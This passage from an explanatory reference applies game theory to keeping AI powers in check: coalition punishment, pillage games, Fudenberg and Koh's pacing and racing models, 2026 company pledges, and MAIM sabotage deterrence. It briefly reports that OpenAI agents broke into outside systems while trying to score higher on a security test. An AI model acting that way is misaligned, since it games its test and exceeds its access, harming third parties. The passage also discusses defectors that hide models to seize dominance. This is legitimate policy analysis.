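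Boyd and Richerson's remedy was to punish those who fail to punish, as well as those who cheat. If most members do this, a member no longer gains by leaving the punishing to others. The ten AI powers could, for example, cut off any member that kept selling chips to a defector. But Boyd and Richerson also showed that this kind of punishment can stabilise almost any rule, including ones that leave everybody worse off. Henrich and Boyd describe a weaker mechanism that also helps. When nearly everyone punishes, breaches are rare and punishing is only a small burden, so even a slight tendency to copy the majority can keep members punishing.

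Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, let punishers check their numbers before acting. Members first have the chance to signal that they are willing to punish, at a cost high enough that bluffing doesn't pay. They punish only if enough others have signalled. Each of n punishers then pays

k/nᵃ,

where k is what a lone punisher would pay. If a is 2, three punishers pay a ninth of k each and a third of k in total, while nine pay 1/81 each and a ninth in total. The whole bill gets smaller as the coalition grows.

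In groups of 18 where cooperation produced twice what cooperators gave up, punishment could last only if punishers waited for at least three others to signal. Even then there were two stable outcomes, one with no punishers and one with a mix of punishers and free riders, and people were better off on average in the second. Moving from the first to the second required either a minimum share of punishers or groups whose members were somewhat related. AI powers have no relatives in this sense, but enough of them could agree to start punishing at the same time. If the total burden of punishing did not fall as the number of punishers grew (a = 1), a far larger share of them would need to start together.

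Punishers in this model gain an advantage only in groups that have just enough of them, because that is where each one makes a difference. The nine therefore face a trade-off, since the more members the coalition can do without, the less reason each has to join. Suppose each is 90% likely to join. If stopping the defector takes all nine, any one member's decision matters 43% of the time (when the other eight all join). That gives each member a strong reason to join, but the coalition still fails 61% of the time. If six are enough, the coalition succeeds 99% of the time, but one member's decision matters only 3% of the time. A member that values the order at 100 would then give up at most about 3 to defend it.

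Paying for punishment in advance avoids some of this. In 2010, Karl Sigmund and colleagues compared *peer punishers*, who punish cheats afterward at their own expense, with *pool punishers*, who pay into a fund beforehand, much as taxpayers pay for a police force. If nobody punished second-order free riders (those who did not support punishment), peer punishment won, because peer punishers spend nothing while nobody cheats. If second-order free riders were punished too, pool punishment won. Anyone who had not paid into the fund could be spotted even when nobody cheated, so free riders could not build up unnoticed as they do among peer punishers. For AI powers, such a fund might be a jointly owned force or monitoring agency, which raises the question of who controls it.

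*A Narrow Road to Cooperation* (Boyd and Mathew 2007) discusses a model by Christoph Hauert and colleagues in which members can opt out of the common project and live on what they produce alone. Opting out breaks up a population of free riders and lets punishers spread even when they start out rare. AI powers may not have this choice, since a superintelligent defector could overpower those who opted out along with everyone else.

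### When the coalition turns on its own members

The coalition could also attack an innocent member, because nine members strong enough to defeat a defector are also strong enough to rob one that has done nothing wrong.

The economist James Jordan studied this danger in 2006 using *pillage games*, in which a group can take wealth from any less powerful group at no cost. In the simplest version, a group's power is the total wealth of its members.

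Suppose three members each own a third of the total. Any two of them, with 2/3 between them, can rob the other member and then hold half each. Neither of the two can then beat the other, so the robbing stops. Equal shares among three are therefore unstable even if the members look ahead, because the two robbers correctly expect to keep what they took.

With four equal members, looking ahead does help. Three of them could rob the fourth and end up with a third each, but two of them would then turn on the third, as just described. Each of the three can see that it might be next, so they don't attack. A division such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 is stable for a similar reason. If the rich member attacks one of the poor ones, the other poor one joins the defence because it knows it would be next, and the two together are as strong as the attacker.

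Jordan proved that a division is stable exactly when each member's share is everything, a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, or nothing. An equal division among ten members is therefore unstable, because eight of them can rob the other two and settle at an eighth each, up from a tenth.

The numbers depend on pillage always succeeding without losses. If fighting destroyed more than a fifth of the total wealth, the eight attackers would end up with less than they started with. Among three equals, the limit is a third. The danger remains, though, because a coalition could describe an attack on two of its members as punishment, perhaps with weak evidence that they had been building more powerful AI in secret. Members of an egalitarian order would need protection against one another's accusations as well as against defectors.

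### Punishment in the laboratory

People do misuse punishment in experiments. For a study published in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the same game with 1,120 people in 16 cities. In each of ten rounds, four players received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token put in paid every player 0.4 tokens. Players could then spend one token to remove three from another player.

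When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 18.0 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. In some cities, players punished mainly those who had given less than they had. In others, they also often punished people who had given as much or more, and cooperation stayed low. Herrmann and colleagues called this *antisocial punishment*. Some of it may have been revenge for earlier punishment, though players didn't know who had punished them.

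Open retaliation is worse. In another experiment published in 2008, Nikos Nikiforakis let players strike back at those who had punished them, and they did so about a quarter of the time. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation collapsed, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all. An AI defector would be very well placed to strike back, so this result is probably the most worrying of the three for an order without a common force.

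The strength of punishment also matters. Nikiforakis and Hans-Theo Normann varied how many tokens a target lost for each token spent on punishment, from one to four. People contributed more when punishment was stronger, but weak punishment could not stop cooperation from decaying and left the groups worse off. In 2010 they and Brian Wallace gave players in the same group different punishing power. These groups cooperated about as well as groups of equals with the same average power. The strong members punished more and earned more.

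That last result is mildly encouraging, since real AI powers will never be exactly equal. However, the strong players' advantage was fixed, and they could not use it to disarm the others. Face-to-face groups may do better than these anonymous ones. Boyd and colleagues note that punishment is often highly effective in experiments where people can talk or coordinate.

### What would be left of the band

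It is hard for a forager to hide preparations from a few dozen people who live together and gossip every day. A training run in a data centre is easier to hide, and the people who might have gossiped about it may no longer work there. Instead of relying on what members notice in daily life, the coalition would have to continuously measure each member's computers, energy and weapons. It would also have to measure relative strength, because in Gavrilets's model errors in judging strength make helpers less likely to step in.

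Weapons made the bands more equal because everyone had them. Boehm gives the example of Hadza men, who hunt with lethal weapons and can kill someone they fear in an ambush or while he sleeps, however skilled a hunter he is. A large AI power has no such moment of weakness, and it can keep copies of its systems in many places. Some cheap means of attack may remain, such as sabotaging chips or cutting power lines, and the coalition would benefit from keeping its members vulnerable to them. But this means limiting everyone's defences, and an order of self-reliant powers needs strong defences.

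The foragers could also restrain a bully because he needed them to live well. Exile in the Arctic was close to a death sentence, and a leader could not lead if his followers walked away. A company or state today also needs thousands of people and hundreds of suppliers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Once AI supplies the force and the labour, a defector no longer needs their consent, and ostracism may do it little harm.

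Members would probably depend on each other longest for chips, because making them requires specialised machines and materials from many countries. As long as no member can replace its computers alone, the others can cut off a defector's supply of new ones without using force, though the defector would keep those it already has. A member that began to build its own complete supply chain would be preparing to do without the others, who would have to decide whether to stop it before it had broken any rule.

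## Rival companies that slow down as long as the others do

A coalition of equals needs members who will attack a defector or cut off its supplies. A few leading AI companies might restrain one another with a milder threat, to speed up if any of them does. Such an order needs no treaty or police. Second-order free riders are also less of a problem, because when a rival races, a company can punish it by racing too, which is usually also in the company's own interest.

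In 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh studied this kind of restraint in two models. In both, two companies care only about profit, and AI that advances too far can cause a disaster that puts both out of business.

### Keeping level with safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model companies that each choose their speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A company's capability is the sum of its past progress. The *safety threshold* is the highest capability that safety research and public institutions can handle at the time. It rises at a constant speed g, which is below 1, so companies that keep racing eventually exceed it. Companies that *pace* develop at speed g and stay on the threshold.

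Only the more capable company's AI matters for safety. As long as it is on or below the threshold, nothing can go wrong. Above the threshold, disaster strikes with a *hazard* λ, the rate at which it arrives per unit of time, and it ends both companies' profits for good, whoever caused it. Until then, a company with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profit at the rate

e^(aA − bB).

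Each company's progress raises its own profit at rate a and lowers its rival's profit at rate b. Since a is larger than b, both companies earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh allow the hazard to rise as AI moves further above the threshold, but a constant hazard λ is enough to show how the model works. Suppose a = 2, b = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3. If both companies pace from the threshold, their profits grow at rate g(a − b) = 0.5, and each company is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times its initial profit. If both race, profits grow at rate a − b = 1 but may end at any moment, so each company is worth 1/(3 − 1 + λ) times its initial profit. The table also includes a company that races forever while its rival never notices and keeps pacing.

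| Hazard λ | Both pace | Both race | Race alone, unnoticed | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.400 | 0.286 | 0.333 | Pacing |

The boundaries between the three regions are **(1 − g)(a − b)** and **(1 − g)a**, or 0.5 and 1 with these numbers.

**When λ is below 0.5, no threat of punishment can sustain pacing.** Racing adds (1 − g)(a − b) to the growth of both companies' profits, which outweighs the hazard. A company that races from a tie sets the frontier by itself, so it faces the same danger whatever its rival does, and a slower rival only adds to its profit. At λ = 0.3, its payoff is therefore at least 0.435 even under the worst punishment available, compared with 0.4 from pacing.

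**Between 0.5 and 1, both pacing and racing are equilibria.** Both companies prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company on the threshold is 0.1 ahead of its rival. If it slows down until the rival catches up and both then pace, its payoff is about 0.370. If the rival keeps racing after catching up, the leader's payoff is 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get from racing all along. So the leader slows down only if it expects the rival to pace too.

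**Above 1, a company with a lead slows down even if its rival never will.** Dropping from full speed to speed g reduces its profit growth by (1 − g)a and removes the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. The rival's effect b doesn't matter, because the rival races either way. It is therefore no longer an equilibrium for both companies to race forever from every position. But two companies that are exactly level can still get stuck racing if they see each other's progress late, because if one slows down alone, its rival keeps advancing the frontier.

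Of the two games at the start of this reference, a hazard of 0.9 gives the prisoner's dilemma, in which a company does best by racing unnoticed, and a hazard of 1.5 gives the stag hunt.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because the companies have to give up less speed. With g = 0.9 and a constant hazard, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2. More patience makes pacing possible in more cases if the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, because patient companies care more about the greater dangers later in the race.

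Whether restraint holds also depends on where the companies start. If AI is already above the threshold, they must pause and live with the danger until safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.9, the model's formulas imply that two evenly matched companies would rather race for ever than wait longer than about 0.12 units of time. Companies that could have sustained restraint from the threshold may therefore be unable to do so if they start a little later.

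The best arrangement for the companies may not be the safest. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard and the discount rate are both low enough, there is an equilibrium in which the companies take turns developing beyond the threshold. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but the public bears a risk that pacing would have avoided.

### The threat to race for ever, and how fast it must work

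Companies sustain pacing through a grim trigger, in which any defection leads to permanent racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary, companies can pace permanently from the threshold if and only if pacing is at least as good for each of them as joint racing, both now and at every capability they will later reach. The threat is then credible for the same reason as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

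If two companies carried out the grim threat and raced forever at a hazard of 0.9, they would be certain to meet disaster, after 1.1 units of time on average. If they discovered a breach very early, both might do better to forgive it and go back to pacing, but a company that expects forgiveness has less to fear from committing a breach. A false alarm would do as much harm as a real breach. Fudenberg and Koh rule out false alarms by assuming that companies observe each other's past progress without error.

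They do allow for delay. AI companies develop and use models internally before they release them, and rivals may learn how good a model is only when it comes out. Suppose this takes L units of time. A company that starts racing today then enjoys L units in which its rival still paces, measured from the release of its first faster model. During that time its profit grows at rate a − bg = 1.5. Subtracting this from the discount rate of 3 and adding the hazard of 0.9 gives a net rate of decline of 2.4, so the period is worth

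(1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4.

After the discovery both race, profits grow at rate 1, and the net rate of decline is 3 − 1 + 0.9 = 2.9. This later period is worth e^(−2.4L)/2.9. Pacing remains an equilibrium as long as the two together do not exceed 0.4. At the longest tolerable lag they are equal to it:

1/2.4 − e^(−2.4L) × (1/2.4 − 1/2.9) = 0.4.

This gives e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, so **L ≈ 0.61**. By the time its rival responds, the racer is 0.30 ahead in capability. It keeps this lead forever because both companies then move at full speed, and the lead makes its profit about 36% higher than if the rival had kept up.

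The longest tolerable lag depends heavily on how dangerous the race is.

| Hazard λ | Longest lag, r = 3 | Longest lag, r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 2.03 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

The last row has no limit because a company would not benefit from racing even if its rival never found out. Near the lower boundary, almost any delay in finding out is too long.

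These numbers are illustrative, and the unit of time has no fixed length. If it is a year, the lag of 0.61 units is about seven months, but the companies are extremely impatient, valuing profits a year away at only 5% of profits today. If it is ten years, the lag is about six years and the discount rate is a more ordinary 30% a year, but joint racing adds only about 10% a year to profits, which is very slow for AI.

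Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until the company releases it. That assumption fits a company that wants customers, but one that wanted to dominate could keep its best model secret and use it for research or for an attack. Rivals who judged the company by its products might never discover the breach.

### Racing to ruin

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that race from the start and each decide when to stop for good, with no safety threshold to wait for. The danger comes from advancing the frontier, so it ends once both have stopped, and they can then benefit from the technology they have.

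If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier ends up between two bounds. The lower bound is the point at which a company would stop if its rival had never advanced. The upper bound is the point at which it would stop if it always believed its rival was about to freeze at its current level. A company that believed this would overestimate the profits from continuing, because real rivals keep advancing. Once the danger outweighs even these overestimated profits, a company left racing alone would stop. Its rival can therefore stop first, knowing that the other will see this and follow. Fudenberg and Koh note that the same reasoning works for more than two companies.

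In one of their examples, the companies compete for shares of a prize, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by about half with each unit of progress. With moderately strong competition, the lower bound is about 1.9 units of progress, with a 44% chance of disaster on the way, and the upper bound is about 3.5 units, with a 78% chance. Perfect observation therefore ends the race, but possibly very late.

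Slow monitoring can remove even that limit. Suppose each company learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. The company that stops first makes no progress while its rival pulls ahead and the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough, stopping first is never worthwhile, and there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes. In Fudenberg and Koh's main numerical example, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. That threshold is high, given that a disaster would arrive after one unit on average, because two companies that know each other to be rational gain so much from stopping that even a small chance of a timely response makes it worthwhile to stop first. With faster monitoring, both eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to go first, so the race continues briefly as they wait.

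**Distrust** makes the problem much harder. Each company may now be either rational or a fanatic that never stops, and its rival doesn't know which. Fudenberg and Koh find three zones:

- With low trust, both companies race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- With intermediate trust, rational companies may all stop at an agreed moment, or they may all race for ever.
- With high trust, it pays to stop first, and the chance that two rational companies never stop shrinks quickly as trust rises.

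Better monitoring can move companies from the middle zone into the worst one. The next table uses the same example and assumes each company thinks its rival has an 8.3% chance of being rational. It gives the value of four plans for different average delays in detecting a stop.

| Average delay | Stop together | Wait to see the rival stop | Stop first | Race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
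| 1 unit | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.25 units | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

With a delay of 4 units, a company that waits for proof keeps racing long after its rival has stopped and risks a disaster that stopping would have prevented, so it does better to stop at the agreed moment. With a delay of 1 unit, proof arrives sooner and waiting is the better plan. But each company knows that the other will wait too, and since stopping first is worse than racing, neither stops. Stopping first is the better choice only when the delay is much shorter, because a rational rival will then follow quickly. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the agreement fails at this level of trust when the average delay is between roughly 0.6 and 2.3 units.

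Modest improvements in transparency could therefore do harm if the companies had been relying on a common stopping date. The finding depends on companies being unable to resume once they stop. Real companies can threaten to resume if a rival fails to stop. Fudenberg and Koh expect such threats to allow earlier stopping, though the threats could also sustain races beyond the upper bound.

If powerful AI stays dangerous after its development stops, a pause doesn't end the risk. Companies that already face a high, constant danger have little future profit left to protect, and Fudenberg and Koh show that raising this danger makes them race for longer.

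### If a company expects to win safely

In both models, companies slow down almost entirely because they fear a shared disaster. Without any hazard, racing always beats pacing, and in *Racing to Ruin* the companies never stop. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits lost in a disaster. Real directors who also care about their own lives and everyone else's would be easier to restrain, but only if they believe in the danger.

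If the true hazard is 0.9 but one company estimates it at 0.3, that company expects to do better by racing no matter what its rival threatens. If four leading companies each have an independent 80% chance of being worried enough to slow down, the chance that all four are worried enough is only 41%.

Progress in safety can therefore work against restraint. Research that raises the safety threshold faster favours pacing, but a method that makes very powerful AI reliably obey its owner lowers the hazard. In the example, a fall in the hazard from 0.9 to 0.4 would make pacing impossible. A post-AGI order has to survive this change, because a defector is most dangerous when it can control the AI it builds.

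Neither model includes a decisive strategic advantage. A lead brings extra profit, but the rival always stays in business and can respond by racing. Deterrence also holds only by a small margin. With a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 0.3 units, half the longest lag at which deterrence still works, defection is worth 0.382 and pacing is worth 0.4. Defection would become the better choice if the defector's position after discovery were worth just 11% more than the model assumes, and control over everyone else would surely add more than that.

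### What the companies did in 2026

The companies' leaders have described their situation much as Fudenberg and Koh do. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. If they meant what they said, their companies were in a stag hunt or the middle region of the pacing model.

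In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies' systems while trying to score higher on a security test, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had paused training and said the company might have to pace development. The same month, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They did not ask their employers to slow down alone, and they cited the competitive pressure against doing so.

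On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI expressed support that day. Public statements like these might help companies stop racing and slow down together, but a company that intended to race would have said the same things. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, had doubted that Anthropic's earlier talk of a coordinated slowdown was sincere.

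Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that an agreement to slow down gives customers less for their money and breaks antitrust law (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing needs no contract, so it could in principle continue even if the plaintiffs win. But where pacing and racing are both equilibria, companies that cannot talk to each other may have trouble settling on pacing or agreeing where the safety threshold lies. Amodei had already asked the government to mediate such talks or at least make them possible.

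On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic also promised to try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

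In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated for the AI Futures Project how much time these steps would gain.

| Measure | Median effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over research | Full automation of AI research comes 2 weeks later, and of nearly all office work 4 weeks later |
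| 60–90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 months later, and of nearly all office work 3.5–5 months later |

The training delay achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low, but correcting it would not change the conclusion. A rival that watched only the large training runs would see a six-week pause, even though Anthropic's speed, as Fudenberg and Koh define it, had barely changed. A few weeks before the announcement, the evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

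The delay may still be useful as a signal, since the company gives something up and others can check that it did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic sends a stronger signal in the other direction by trying to lead the race. It does this so that others will copy its safety practices, but it also induces them to race. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that deciding case by case to slow down was not enough, and that pacing had to be predictable and verifiable across all the leading companies.

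The most direct way to shorten the detection lag is to let outsiders see models before release. In his September essay, Amodei calls giving assessors roughly an employee's access the key step in verifying any promise to pace, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposes making such assessors compulsory. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had this access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed range of work. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication.

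Fudenberg and Koh name METR as an example of an outside evaluator that could make pacing easier to sustain. Rivals would need information like METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed, because it describes progress inside the company and not only its products. But each delay before publication adds to the lag before rivals find out, and the assessors work under terms the companies have accepted. A company could presumably end the arrangement before starting a secret project, though its rivals would then have reason to suspect one.

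Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison with bank examiners. Examiners influence banks because a government can penalise banks for what the examiners find, and METR has no such power behind it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the assessors don't need that power because rivals punish a breach by racing. The objection is much stronger when a company doesn't mind a race, because the threat of one won't deter it.

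### What the rivals would have to see and do

Each company would have to know how fast the others are advancing, including with unreleased models. Assessors would need to track the computing power used for research, the results of internal tests and the use of AI to build better AI, as well as training runs and product launches. Their findings would have to reach the rivals within the longest delay the arrangement could tolerate, which might be months or much less. The assessments would also have to cover every company able to catch up with the leaders. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, so a pact among American companies alone could not restrain everyone for long.

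The companies would also need a shared measure of the safety threshold, because without one they could not tell whether a rival was keeping to the agreed pace or cheating. If they planned to stop completely and had little trust in each other, the best arrangement would be either a fixed common date or very fast proof that the others had stopped. An arrangement between these two could leave each company waiting for the others to stop first.

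Companies that slow down together can punish a breach only if they can return to full speed at once. A company that had dismissed its researchers or sold its chips during a long pause could not, and its rivals would know. The threat of a race also deters only companies that would rather keep to the slower pace. A company that expects to win and to control its AI would already be preparing to race, so its rivals would need some other way to slow it down.

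## Rival states that threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects

States can do more than companies to slow down a rival that starts racing to build more powerful AI. They can break into its computers, block its supply of chips or bomb its data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an order that rests on such threats, called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). The name comes from *mutual assured destruction* (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

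### Who threatens whom

The main parties are the United States and China. Each warns the other that it will sabotage any AI project that seems about to give the other a decisive strategic advantage or to escape human control. Each holds back its own most dangerous projects because it expects the same treatment. Hendrycks and his co-authors think great powers would make such threats anyway, since a state that let a rival succeed might not survive. Their proposal is meant to make the threats predictable.

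The threats form an escalation ladder. It starts with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A state starts at the bottom and climbs only if the rival carries on, so the rival has several chances to back down.

The clearest trigger for sabotage is an *intelligence recursion*, in which a large fleet of AIs develops the next generation of AI without human researchers. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) lists measures that should keep the order stable. States should say in advance which projects they would sabotage and how far they would go, and keep discussing their red lines. They should let one another check data centres and the location of chips. They should also avoid hardening their AI projects so heavily that a rival takes it for a bid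 for dominance.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence effective. The table gives the main differences.

| | Nuclear retaliation | Preventive sabotage of AI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | Missiles in flight | A project that might soon bring dominance |
| How well the other side sees it | Clearly, and in time to react | In part, or not at all |
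| Does the response work? | Almost certainly | Unclear, since a rival can rebuild or move its project |
| What happens to a state that waits | It can still strike back | It may lose the ability to act |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this criticism judges MAIM by the wrong standard. MAIM works by pre-emption, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, so it needs neither a force that survives a first strike nor proof of who carried out an attack. But relying on pre-emption makes the time condition decisive. A state has to discover a rival's AI project, decide to act and complete the sabotage before the point of no return, whereas a nuclear power with submarines at sea loses little by waiting to be sure.

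*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) shows that fear of a shared disaster doesn't make waiting more attractive. Suppose that superintelligence escapes control with probability p whoever builds it, harming each side by D. If it stays under control, the first builder gets V and the other side gets S. In a simplified version of Tan's model, going first is worth (1 − p)V − pD and going second is worth (1 − p)S − pD. The difference is (1 − p)(V − S), so D doesn't affect the choice. A state that is sure its rival will build therefore has no reason to let the rival go first, however terrible the disaster would be. Tan's model only lets states race or wait. If a state can also sabotage its rival, D matters again, and the more the state fears losing control of AI, the more reason it has to strike, because stopping the project avoids the disaster.

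### Strike or wait

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models the choice of whether to strike a rival as a simple game. State B watches state A, which may be about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If B strikes, it loses c from the conflict. If B waits, it loses a larger amount, V, if A takes over, and nothing if A does not. B therefore strikes when it believes the chance of being dominated is above c/V. With V = 100 and c = 20, B strikes if it puts that chance above 20%.

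B's evidence is noisy, though. To extend the example, suppose that there is a one in ten chance that A is running a secret project, and that B's intelligence service combines its evidence into a single score. The score averages 0 if A is innocent and 2 if A is guilty, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. B strikes if the score is above some cut-off, and a strike always stops the project. A's payoffs are the same as in the earlier deterrence example: 100 for life inside the order, 1,000 for winning, and 0 if B strikes, whether or not A is guilty.

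| Cut-off | Chance of striking an innocent A | Chance of missing a project | Average cost to B | Value to A of holding back | Value to A of building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 11.2 | 50 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 7% | 8.1 | 69 | 67 |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 6.1 | 84 | 159 |
| 1.5 | 7% | 31% | 5.7 | 93 | 309 |
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 6.4 | 98 | 500 |

Of these cut-offs, B loses least with 1.5, but it then misses nearly a third of projects, and A does much better by building. To deter A, B has to lower the cut-off to about 0.5 and accept a 31% chance of attacking an innocent rival. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects an attack anyway has less to lose by building.

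Even then, B may not want to carry out the threat. If A never built, B would know that every alarm was false and would stop striking, and A could then build safely. Unless B can bind itself to strike, permanent restraint is not an equilibrium of this one-off game. In one equilibrium, A builds about 39% of the time and B strikes about 55% of the time, with a third of the strikes hitting A when it is not building. In another, A always builds and B always strikes. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium. It does in this game, but both equilibria involve strikes.

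Much better monitoring would change this. If inspections raised the average score of a guilty rival from 2 to 4, B could deter A while striking an innocent rival only about once in 300 cases. In the corresponding equilibrium, A would build about 1% of the time.

### Why the pressure to strike grows

B can usually wait and look again. Let h be the chance that A passes the point of no return before B's next look, and suppose that this look will show for certain whether there is a project. If B now thinks a project exists with probability p, waiting costs it p[hV + (1 − h)c] on average. Striking at once is better when

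**p > c / [hV + (1 − h)c].**

| Chance that the next look comes too late | How sure B must be to strike now |
|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

When B has plenty of time left, it waits until it is almost certain before attacking, but at the last moment it attacks even if it is only 20% sure. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) found a similar pattern in a model of nuclear programmes. The observing state waits until a bomb seems imminent and then attacks, but sometimes the bomb surprises it or the war turns out to have been a mistake.

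How sure B must be before it strikes therefore depends heavily on how fast AI can improve itself. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have recursive self-improvement taking "months to years" to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, thinks it could be too fast for rivals to identify and respond to. Suppose B reviews its evidence monthly and the point of no return is equally likely to fall at any time in the next year. B then strikes when it is 75% sure. If the point of no return will instead fall within two months, B strikes when it is 33% sure, and if within less than a month, when it is 20% sure. A can make the same calculation, which gives it a reason to hurry, hide or attack first.

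B could also ask to inspect its rival's project. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a state with imperfect intelligence that can attack a suspected bomb-builder or demand that it open its facilities. An innocent state may refuse inspection in order to protect its other military secrets, so a refusal doesn't prove guilt.

### Unclear red lines and hidden projects

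Progress in AI, unlike a missile launch, is not a single unmistakable event. Wildeford and Delaney and the MIRI essay warn of "salami slicing", in which a state approaches superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. The speed-up at Anthropic that METR estimated in 2026 would be one such step. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable red line and that deterrence can work without precise ones. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested them. But that threat works partly because everyone would notice if the power grid failed, whereas people outside an AI laboratory might not notice when its last human researcher stopped contributing.

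AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM's proponents admit. Even a state that knew about every data centre might misjudge what the AI inside could do. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say it would be just as dangerous without MAIM. They also argue that the threat of sabotage gives states a way to demand inspections.

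The MIRI essay calls an earlier version of this argument circular, because a state cannot threaten to punish something it needs the inspections to detect. A state could avoid this problem by threatening any large data centre that refuses inspection, since the buildings and their power supply are visible. But some of those facilities may be harmless, and states usually resist such blackmail. Abecassis prefers to set the red line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of them in data centres. Outsiders can monitor these activities more easily, but the earlier line would also delay useful AI.

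### When sabotage only delays

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets for now. They say data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND disagrees. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

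Covert methods may not stop a project either. Developers can restore a spoiled training run from an earlier copy. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges, but it probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to the MIRI essay. Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's projects, and has not seen any kind of attack halt AI development.

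In the game, if a strike stops the project with probability s, B strikes when p > c/(sV). The next table uses invented costs and success rates and keeps V at 100.

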